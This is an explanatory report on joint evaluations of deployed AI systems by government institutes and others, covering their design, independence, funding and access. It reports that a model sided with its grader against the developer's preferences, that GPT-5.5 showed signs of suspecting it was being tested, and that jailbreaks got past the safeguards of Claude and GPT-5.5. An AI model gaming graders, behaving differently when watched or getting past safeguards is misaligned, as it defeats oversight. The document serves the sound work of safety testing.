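# Joint evaluation of deployed AI systems by several independent bodies, and its effect on what developers do

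## What a joint evaluation is and who has run one

In a joint evaluation, two or more organisations evaluate the same AI system, or the same few systems, and share a plan, the work or the published result. Government institutes, public broadcasters and rival AI companies have run them since 2024. Some organisers mainly want to learn how to test AI better, while others want developers to change something, and these aims call for different designs. Most government exercises so far aimed mainly to improve testing, so it would be a bit unfair to judge them only by what developers did afterwards.

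*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. Only the wider definition covers all joint work, because some of it doesn't involve giving a model tasks. An evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system or assesses its developer's practice. The developer is the company that builds the system and can change it. A deployed system is an AI product or model already available to users, together with its safeguards, tools and settings.

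### Testing a model, a product or a company

Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), describes the model as the engine and the AI system as the complete product around it. AI safety institute is the usual name for a government body that tests AI, though the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The product may add filters on inputs and outputs, documents the model can consult, and tools that let it act. The same weakness then leads to different errors. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on that model may invent a refund policy, and an agent (a system that takes actions on its own) may pay out the wrong refund.

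Evaluators usually test a bare model by sending it standard questions and scoring the answers. Singapore AISI advises them to test a finished product by accessing it as a user would, with its filters, tools and memory in place. This is closer to what people experience, but the results depend so much on the setting that they are hard to compare across deployments.

The choice also affects how a developer can reply. If evaluators find that a bare model gives dangerous answers, the developer can fairly say that a filter in the product would have caught them. It can't say this if the evaluators tested the product itself. But a product test may not show which component failed, and the developer needs to know that to fix it.

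Assessing a company's practices requires records, policies and staff interviews as well as tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. A careful test of one model may therefore miss weak security around it, or managers who overrule their safety team. Much of the evidence is confidential, and an outside assessor who works from public documents is largely assessing what the company chose to publish.

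### The forms that joint work takes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes organised a large share of the published joint evaluations. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), traced the network to the Seoul Statement, which governments issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It started work that November with a meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network was now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that the UK would coordinate it.

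The Network has run three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied all three in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. Since then, the Network has mainly produced guidance. UK AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members completed their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and planned to turn to AI agents next.

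The Network's pilot is the clearest example of several bodies running one protocol on the same system. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three ran a set of school mathematics problems and a reading-comprehension test, and the US institute alone ran a third test in fourteen languages. Their technical staff met every week and recorded each choice of prompt and setting. This form is useful because the system stays fixed, so a large disagreement between results suggests a difference in how the evaluators tested it.

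Bodies can instead divide the tasks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's second exercise, in which Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Together the institutes produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and each institute that judged answers covered one to three languages. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in one language each, on slightly different computing set-ups. There are nine names on the cover, but the exercise included only one full set of tests and two partial repeats.

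Singapore led one of the third exercise's two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) records that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the first strand, while France and South Korea ran variations of their own.

Evaluators who want to keep their own methods can run separate evaluations and publish them together. The US and UK institutes did this with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes this as the two institutes' first joint evaluation and the US institute's first evaluation of any kind.

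Individual experts and rival developers can also do the judging. For its AI Safety Index, the non-profit Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The Index is joint only in a loose sense, since one organisation runs it and the graders are individuals. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival developer has the skills and computing power to do this, but also an obvious interest in the result.

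| Who | Which systems | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, first exercise: US, UK and Singapore institutes | Llama 3.1 405B | October–November 2024 | One protocol, run in parallel |
| US and UK institutes | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Published November 2024 | Separate tests, published together |
| Network, second exercise: nine members | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Published February 2025 | Tasks divided by language |
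| Network, third exercise: nine members, without the US | AI agents; models in the fraud and leakage strand identified only by letter | July 2025 | Tasks divided by risk and language |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other's models | 2025 | Rivals testing each other |
| 22 broadcasters | Four AI assistants | 2025 | One protocol, work divided among newsrooms |
| AI Safety Index | Leading AI companies | First edition 2024 | Expert panel grading companies |

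Of these, the broadcasters' study comes closest to testing finished products as the public uses them. The Network's institutes tested models in test environments they had set up themselves, and the US and UK institutes tested a version of Claude that the public did not yet have. There is therefore a good deal less evidence on deployed systems than the number of joint evaluations suggests.

A related kind of project starts from finished products. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. But the firms mostly worked in parallel on different products, so the pilot provides little of the cross-checking that comes from several evaluators examining the same one.

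### The US-UK evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave the two institutes access for a limited period before it released the model on 22 October 2024. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and environments, ran the full tests and wrote up the findings. In many tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and some software tools, proposed an action, saw the result and tried again until it finished or ran out of steps.

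US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards, and describes the two institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". In cybersecurity, the US institute used 40 public challenges, of which the model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The model solved 36% of the challenges that the institute called apprentice level, against 29% for the best comparison model. The two sets of results neither contradict nor confirm each other, because the tasks and the agents differed and small gaps may lie within the margin of error.

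The safeguard results are stronger as a joint finding because the two institutes reached the same conclusion using partly different attacks. The US institute tried public jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse) and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The UK institute used a mix of public and private jailbreaks and also got past them routinely. In biology, the US institute published its findings, but the UK institute withheld its own.

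Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, in December 2024.

### What organisers gain and what they pay

The clearest benefit of a joint evaluation is wider coverage. The second Network exercise needed native speakers of both Farsi and Kiswahili, and few institutes have both. The next benefit is replication, which lets institutes check each other's results. In the pilot, the three institutes' scores on the same mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points until they compared code and found that their own software and settings caused the gap. An institute working alone would have had much less reason to suspect its own score.

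Sharing also reduces the computing power and staff time that each institute needs for evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outside evaluators are often short of resources. Once one institute has translated and checked a set of prompts, the others can use it.

Finally, organisers hope that a joint result will influence developers and governments more than a single institute's result would. This seems plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the other gains. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told FedScoop that the company valued government testers because government has much of the expertise on national security risks. That is a reason to listen to one competent institute, but it is little evidence on whether two would have more influence than one. None of the cases in the table separates the effect of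 an institute's expertise from the effect of institutes working jointly.

The drawbacks are easier to document. The pilot took weekly meetings over about two months to run three public benchmarks, at least two of which the members thought were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. For the second exercise, Singapore had to write an annotation guide and build a tool to calculate the scores, and the members were still refining their definitions of safety while they judged the answers. Breadth also limited depth. Vij and colleagues report results from a single run per language, with few reviewers for most languages.

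Partners also have to compromise on what counts as harmful and on what to publish. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that acceptable use differs between developers and between their two countries. The second exercise named its two models but did not reveal which results belonged to which. That probably made agreement easier, and it suited an exercise about methods, but the public could not tell which developer to question about a given result.

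### From a finding to a changed product

A joint evaluation that aims to change a product has to get through five steps.

1. **Found.** The evaluators observe a fault and satisfy themselves that it lies in the system and not in their own test.
2. **Reported.** They tell the developer, the public or both, in enough detail for someone to act.
3. **Accepted.** The developer agrees that the fault is real and that it should deal with it.
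4. **Fixed.** The developer changes the product, a safeguard, a policy or a release decision.
5. **Verified.** Someone other than the developer checks that the change works.

Evaluators largely control the first two steps. The developer controls the next two, and may reproduce the fault but decide that it is too rare or too expensive to repair. Verification involves both sides, because the evaluators need the developer to give them access to the new version.

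In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluation, the institutes clearly completed the first two steps. They got past the safeguards and shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. Their published summary doesn't cover what followed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a later case, in which the two institutes (the American one had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen its defences.

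Repeated testing of this kind lets evaluators check whether a repair holds. But the account of the repairs comes from the developer that made them, and each institute worked under its own agreement with the company, so we can't conclude that joint work in particular made the difference.

Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so even a verified repair may not last. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

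## Choosing the evaluators: breadth, independence and legitimacy

A developer that gets an unwelcome finding will want to know who made it, what they know about the subject and who paid them. Journalists and governments will ask the same questions. Organisers need good answers before anyone writes a test, because problems with a group's membership are hard to fix after it has published its results.

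### The people an evaluation needs

Organisers can choose evaluators by working back from the claim they hope to make. To say that a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili, they will need clinicians, native speakers and people who use the chatbot for medical advice, as well as engineers to run the tests. A claim that a model can't help a criminal break into a company's network requires security specialists and probably no linguists.

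Native speakers can review a model's answers as well as translate them. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the Network's multilingual exercise. Adan and colleagues note that models in the exercise sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, which a quick check for refusals could easily miss.

People affected by a system's decisions know things that engineers and translators don't. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can both draft emails and screen job applicants. Only the screening may need an independent evaluation, and applicants and recruiters are the people who can explain what a wrong rejection looks like.

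Organisers may also need experts in research methods from outside AI. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly does things its users don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Someone trained in animal behaviour would know that history. Five AI groups that learned testing from one another might all make the same mistake, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the result.

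Organisers have few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often concentrate on particular risks, and a few government agencies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) found that evaluations of general capability are common, but assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices remain uneven. An organiser who just invites the best-known evaluators will therefore probably get a group that is strong on hacking and biology but weak on discrimination.

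The policy paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes a two-step process for finding capable and suitable candidates to build evaluations. Organisers of a joint evaluation can use the same process to choose members, because skilled candidates often have conflicts of interest. The developer, for example, usually knows its model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

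Researchers in environmental policy have studied for decades why decision-makers act on some expert assessments and ignore others. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues compared cases from water management, climate forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries, and concluded that an assessment has to be salient, credible and legitimate to influence decisions. They made the same argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

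- Salience is the relevance of the information to a decision that someone has to make. It depends on timing and scope as well as subject.
- Credibility is whether the audience believes that the information meets scientific and technical standards.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair, and as one that considered the values and concerns of the different people involved.

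An assessment has to reach a minimum on each test, and doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for governments, but it addressed questions they had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put great effort into peer review and vetting participants, but members from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists took part.

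All three depend on the audience's judgement, so one group can accept an assessment that another rejects. Cash and colleagues describe a survey of an aquifer that state officials trusted because the state's best geologists had done it, and that landowners distrusted because those geologists didn't know the local conditions. A joint evaluation of an AI system has at least three audiences: the developer's engineers, governments and the public. Most people in government and the public can't check the technical work themselves, so they judge it by the participants' reputation and by whether interest groups seem to have influenced the result.

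This is why a wider membership can make an evaluation seem fairer but less useful to developers. For example, a small group of security institutes might plan to test whether an AI agent can attack computer networks, and then invite consumer organisations from ten countries to join. More people will probably regard the process as fair. But the new members may care more about online scams, and if the evaluation shifts towards those, the developer's network-security team will find less in it that they can use. The developer can also say that campaigners wrote the test. If the organisers go back to specialists only, they will regain the engineers' interest but lose the consumer groups' support.

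Legitimacy and credibility don't always conflict, though. Before the northern cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen complained that the process was unfair, and they also had evidence the assessors needed, so including them would have made the assessments both more legitimate and more credible.

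An organiser doesn't need every member to be strong on legitimacy, credibility and relevance, because different partners can supply each. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations* describes regional hubs for using satellite data. Respected local hosts gave the hubs legitimacy, leading scientists gave them credibility, and users made the services relevant by helping to design them.

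The evidence behind this framework comes mostly from case studies, none of which concerns AI. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* studied policy experiments by measuring what decision-makers thought of the evidence, because its influence on their actual decisions is hard to demonstrate when so many other factors are involved. The three tests are better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for predicting what a developer will do.

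### Who held authority in the Network's exercises

A long list of members may suggest more shared control than there was. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power a member can have. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what to report. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money that the tests depend on. They divide design authority into two levels. An institute that defines harm and chooses the metrics has framework authority, while one that supplies tasks or translations under someone else's rules has only content authority.

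They applied this to all three of the Network's exercises, coding ten members for each of the first two and nine for the third, for a total of 29 records. For each record, they used the published reports to code the institute's part in the design, whether and how it ran models, how it got access, any problems with the tests in its language, and what credit it received. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so seven of the 29 records contain no documented role. In the table, "contributed" means that an institute worked on translation, annotation, new tasks or analysis but has no recorded model runs.

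| Institute | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No role recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| Canada | No role recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| EU AI Office | No role recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| France | No role recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| Japan | No role recorded | Led and ran models | Contributed |
| Kenya | No role recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
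| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| South Korea | No role recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Contributed | Did not take part |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Institutes ran models in all eight of their leading roles and in only five of their 14 other documented roles. Four of those five were in the third exercise, so the work may have become more evenly shared, but two exercises are too few to call it a trend.

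Kenya gained authority over design but not over infrastructure. In the second exercise, it annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, it was one of only two non-lead institutes that contributed new tasks. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed the leads' framework. Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, and Kenya is the only one of them with no record of running a model.

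National income alone doesn't explain this, because Canada's position is close to Kenya's. Canada translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and Farsi again in the third, but the reports don't record it running a model in either. Australia never led an exercise but ran its own tests in both. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the third exercise without designing any new parts.

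The study also covers twelve African evaluation projects, two of which are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises. Teams that controlled the design but depended on others for computing power or model access had partial independence at most. Uhura's team designed its own benchmark in six African languages but tested the models through the developers' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. SAfriSenti, a South African language project, used university computers and paid cloud services, and Adan and colleagues rate its independence as high, limited only by its reliance on volunteers. They admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

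The practical concern for an organiser is that members can't correct errors in tools they don't control. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had no documented control over the scoring, so the people most likely to notice the errors had little power to fix them. We can't tell whether sharing authority better would have prevented the errors.

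The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so some roles may have gone unreported. The documents also don't show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada and Kenya, for example, may have preferred to specialise in languages. Only interviews could settle this, and Adan and colleagues plan to carry them out.

### Who leads and who settles disputes

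A joint evaluation of any size needs a steering group and a testing team. The steering group agrees on the question, the membership, the definitions of harm and the rules for publication. The testing team runs the tests, keeps the records and reports the results. Separating the two prevents members with a political or commercial interest from adjusting scores, and prevents engineers from deciding alone what a whole country should regard as harmful. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for licensed verification bodies in the United States. A separate body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, and the evaluators wouldn't decide which risks call for government action.

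Organisers can easily lose this separation when they work out the details. The institutes in the multilingual exercise discussed the categories of harm together, but the scores depended on Singapore's annotation guide and scoring tool. The scoring of many borderline answers depends on the wording of such a guide, so a steering group should approve the guide as well as the list of categories. If it approves only the list, it gives up much of its authority.

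The best-equipped institute will usually lead, because it has the staff and the computing power. The drawback is that one organisation then writes the rules, runs the tests and analyses the results. Organisers can reduce this risk with fairly few extra resources by giving a second member the means to rerun a sample, as Australia and Japan each did in one language.

Members should also agree before the first test on who will settle which disputes. If two institutes get different scores on the same questions, the testing team can compare code and rerun the questions. If reviewers disagree about whether an answer in Korean is harmful, Korean speakers should decide, and the report should record the minority view. The steering group should decide whether to publish an embarrassing result, under a rule it adopted before anyone knew the result. The developer should be able to correct factual errors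 but have no vote.

The chair of a joint evaluation needs the trust of more than one side. In southwest Nebraska, Cash and colleagues found that two local officials brought farmers, state managers and scientists together to model an aquifer. Each official answered to a locally elected board and to the state or its university. The farmers could say which questions mattered to them, while the scientists kept control of the modelling and the peer review. Several districts in Texas that lacked such links made little progress on similar models. An AI evaluation could copy this arrangement by appointing a chair who answers both to the testing institutes and to organisations that represent the system's users.

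### Who pays the evaluators and where they come from

Most of the evaluations developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Different developers often use the same outside evaluators and fund some of those they use. The rest of the money comes largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain.

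The mapping covers only disclosed funding and evaluations that developers chose to mention. Its 68% figure therefore describes system cards and doesn't measure the share of all AI testing that is internal.

Each way of funding evaluators has its own problem. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluators usually work at a developer's invitation or under a contract the developer pays for, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. The two firms' press releases didn't mention the potential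 conflict of interest.

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without receiving a fee. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. The same incentive probably affects other evaluators that depend on developers for access.

Philanthropic money avoids some of this but has its own weaknesses. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Critics can then say that the policy groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He also thinks evaluators are under pressure to produce alarming results about what models can do, because these attract attention. Philanthropy can also fund public bodies' evidence. Founders Pledge, which directs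 donations, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for manipulation evaluations that Apart is carrying out for the EU AI Office. This is not improper, but an organiser who looks only at the names on a report's cover would miss it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. This would be an improvement, because no evaluator would depend on a single company that it tests. But all the evaluators would depend on the same fund, so who runs it would matter a great deal. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the new plans for outside evaluators left their funding unresolved.

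Staff move between these organisations too. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She left in 2022, partly because she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations, and says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her case shows that evaluators can share a background with a developer without being sympathetic to it. The bigger risk is that people who trained in the same places will worry about the same dangers and overlook the same faults.

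Agreement between evaluators in a joint evaluation is strong evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If n evaluators make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, then by a standard formula their average is about as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) fully independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody can work out the true figure from a list of funders. But one member with different funders, training and methods may well add more than several who resemble the existing ones.

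### A small expert group or a broad one

Supporters of a small group start from the purpose of outside testing, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes as adding expertise and perspective to a developer's internal safety work. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the right mix of assessments depends on how close the model is to thresholds of dangerous capability, where people will use it, what expertise the developer already has and which risks are of concern. On this view, a member who can't help answer the technical question mainly slows the work. Small groups also find it easier to keep secrets. UK AISI withheld its biology results from the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though only two institutes had taken part, and most security teams would be reluctant to share a working attack with a dozen organisations.

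Supporters of a broad group reply that somebody has to decide which risks matter before the specialists can start. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks and the companies that build the most advanced models, and neglect everyday harms in the places where people use AI. They warn that evaluation on the developers' terms will reinforce a "narrow, developer-centered purpose". Adan and colleagues argue that the evidence will be legitimate only if evaluators from the affected regions help write the framework. Even technically skilled evaluators won't test for the scams Kenyan users face if none of them knows what those scams are.

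A small group is the better choice where the dangerous knowledge is itself secret, as in biology and much of cybersecurity. For products that the public already uses, a broad group seems better, because the faults depend so much on the user's language, local habits and purpose. Organisers can often use both kinds of group at different stages. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought together regional groups to set the agenda, then handed the analysis to a more select group of experts. An AI evaluation that copies this should bring the broad group back to judge the answers and discuss the conclusions, so that its role doesn't end with shaping the questions.

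### Judging a proposed membership

Because each of the three tests has a threshold, it makes sense to judge a proposed group by its weakest point rather than its average. Doing so requires information about the group and its work. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works, recommends that evaluation reports disclose who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access to resources, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. An organiser can write most of this down before testing starts, and anyone reviewing the plan can then ask the following questions.

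1. Does someone in the group have direct knowledge of every language, country and risk that the final claim will mention? If not, the organisers should recruit that person or narrow the claim.
2. What can each member decide? Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring. This may be too much for a large group, but the report should then call the remaining members contributors and not evaluators.
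3. Could a second member rerun the main tests without help from the lead? This requires direct access to the model and enough computing power.
4. Who has the final word on the scope, on disputed answers and on publication? The plan should name them, and they shouldn't include the developer or a funder.
5. Who funds each member, what other business does it do with the developer, and where did its senior staff work before? If several members give the same answers, the report shouldn't present their agreement as independent confirmation.
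6. Would the developer's engineers and the system's users each find at least one member whose judgement they trust? The organisers can simply ask them.
7. May members publish their own conclusions, and may they keep using the data and tools that they helped to build? A member that loses both when the project ends can't check whether the developer later fixed the problem.

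## Getting access to the same system on fair terms

Members of a joint evaluation can check each other's results only if they test the same system. If their versions differ, the developer can also dismiss the results as out of date. Members need enough access to the system to support the claims they want to make, and the developer usually decides how much they get.

### What each level of access can show

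Suppose a group wants to know whether an AI assistant will help criminals write fraudulent messages. The members can begin with the public app, where they can see what a criminal with an ordinary account would get. But they won't learn why the assistant refused or complied, and the app may not show which version of the model answered.

Members can use the paid programming interface, or API, to send the model thousands of prompts from their own software. They can often choose the model version and settings, but the API may leave out the finished product's filters, memory and tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's coding agent, because users are likely to work with Codex rather than a stripped-down interface.

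If the assistant refuses to write the message, the members still don't know whether it could have written a good one. To find out, they need a version with the safeguards removed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and SecureBio have both tested such versions. Running the same prompts with and without safeguards also shows how much would go wrong if someone bypassed the safeguards.

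Model internals include the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the copies a developer saves along the way. Developers can also share the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it didn't seem to be hiding its abilities. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these cases and none of the comparison cases. Evaluators who saw only the answers would have had no reason for caution.

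Copies of a model saved during training can show when a problem began. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an Apollo study of copies from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, with some extra training added by Apollo for the experiment. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier copy sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later copy 87% of the time.

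The deepest level is access to a company's documents and staff. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This kind of access can show what a company knew about a fault and who decided to accept it, which evaluators can't learn by prompting the system. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisation deploying a system, rather than its developer, usually holds the complaints, incident records and evidence of how people use it, if anyone collects them at all. To evaluate a hospital's chatbot, a group would need the hospital's cooperation as well as the developer's.

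Developers may also treat members of the same group differently. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only American organisations and UK AISI access to its Mythos model. If the ten members of the Network had tried to evaluate Mythos jointly, most of them would have had no access to it.

### Why the same name can mean different systems

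A developer can change the model or the software around it without changing the product's name. According to Transformer, Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse for a time, and blamed bugs that it had since fixed. Two teams that tested Claude Code a few weeks apart might have got different results for that reason alone.

Evaluators' accounts can differ too. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 to refuse worrying cybersecurity requests unless they came from people it had vetted. A security institute with a vetted account and a university with an ordinary one would therefore get different answers to the same request. Filters and features can also vary by country, so an organiser can't assume that testers in Nairobi and Paris are using the same system.

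Test results for the same model depend heavily on the harness and budget that evaluators choose. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. The budget is the amount of text, time or money the model may use. OpenAI cites tests of simulated cyberattacks in which UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Two institutes could easily report different levels of danger because one used a smaller budget.

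Finally, the developer may change the system after the evaluators have finished. This problem goes back at least to GPT-4, whose outside evaluator was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR later split off. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that ARC said a reliable judgement would require testing the final deployed version and letting ARC fine-tune (further train) the model.

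### Keeping the version fixed

Organisers can't stop a developer from updating a public product, but they will probably notice an update if they use the following procedure. It takes little effort compared with the tests themselves.

1. Describe the system before testing starts. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a written plan that names the version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed, with a reason for every later change. OpenAI would have reports state the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget. For a public product, members should add the country, the language, the type of account and whether the memory was on.
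2. Save every prompt and answer with its date and time, and with any version number that the system returns.
3. Run all the tests in one short window, with every member working on the same days. If the developer is cooperating, ask it to freeze the version or at least to announce changes.
4. Choose a fixed subset of prompts that covers each language and risk. Run it twice at the start, to see how much the answers vary anyway, and once more at the end.
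5. If the final run differs by more than the first two did, treat the results as coming from two systems. Retest or report the periods separately, and don't average them.

The subset has to be fairly large. If an assistant fails about 20% of 200 prompts, its failure rate can differ by up to about eight percentage points between two independent runs by chance (95% range). With 800 prompts, the range shrinks to about four points. Repeating the same prompts usually reduces the noise further, and comparing the two initial runs will show by how much.

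A downloadable model avoids most of this trouble. Nobody could alter the copies of Llama 3.1 405B that the three institutes used in the Network's pilot. But a company that builds a product on such a model can still change the product, and tests of the model won't reveal that change.

### GPT-5.5 and the final safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. UK AISI judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. It also found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on its safeguards to block ordinary users' access to these capabilities.

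UK AISI also tested the safeguards. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They used Codex to build a harness that kept the attack in place from one exchange to the next, and the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI said it had since dealt with the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its finding applied only to an earlier version of the safeguards.

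Shakeel Hashim argues in his Transformer article that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He accepts that the new safeguards may hold, and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans give some further protection. His criticism still seems right, because OpenAI itself ran the testing campaigns it used to approve its fix.

A contract would have had to give UK AISI the exact launch configuration, in working order, with a fixed number of days to test it before release and extra days if access failed. It would also have had to require notice of later changes to the safeguards and let the institute publicly report that it couldn't complete a test. The parties should also agree on the amount of testing effort, because experts who fail to find a jailbreak in six hours haven't shown that none exists.

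The hardest question is whether the release should wait for the result. A developer in a hurry will probably refuse to wait. The next best option would then be a retest in the first days after release, since the developer could still tighten the safeguards.

### Testing with and without the developer's consent

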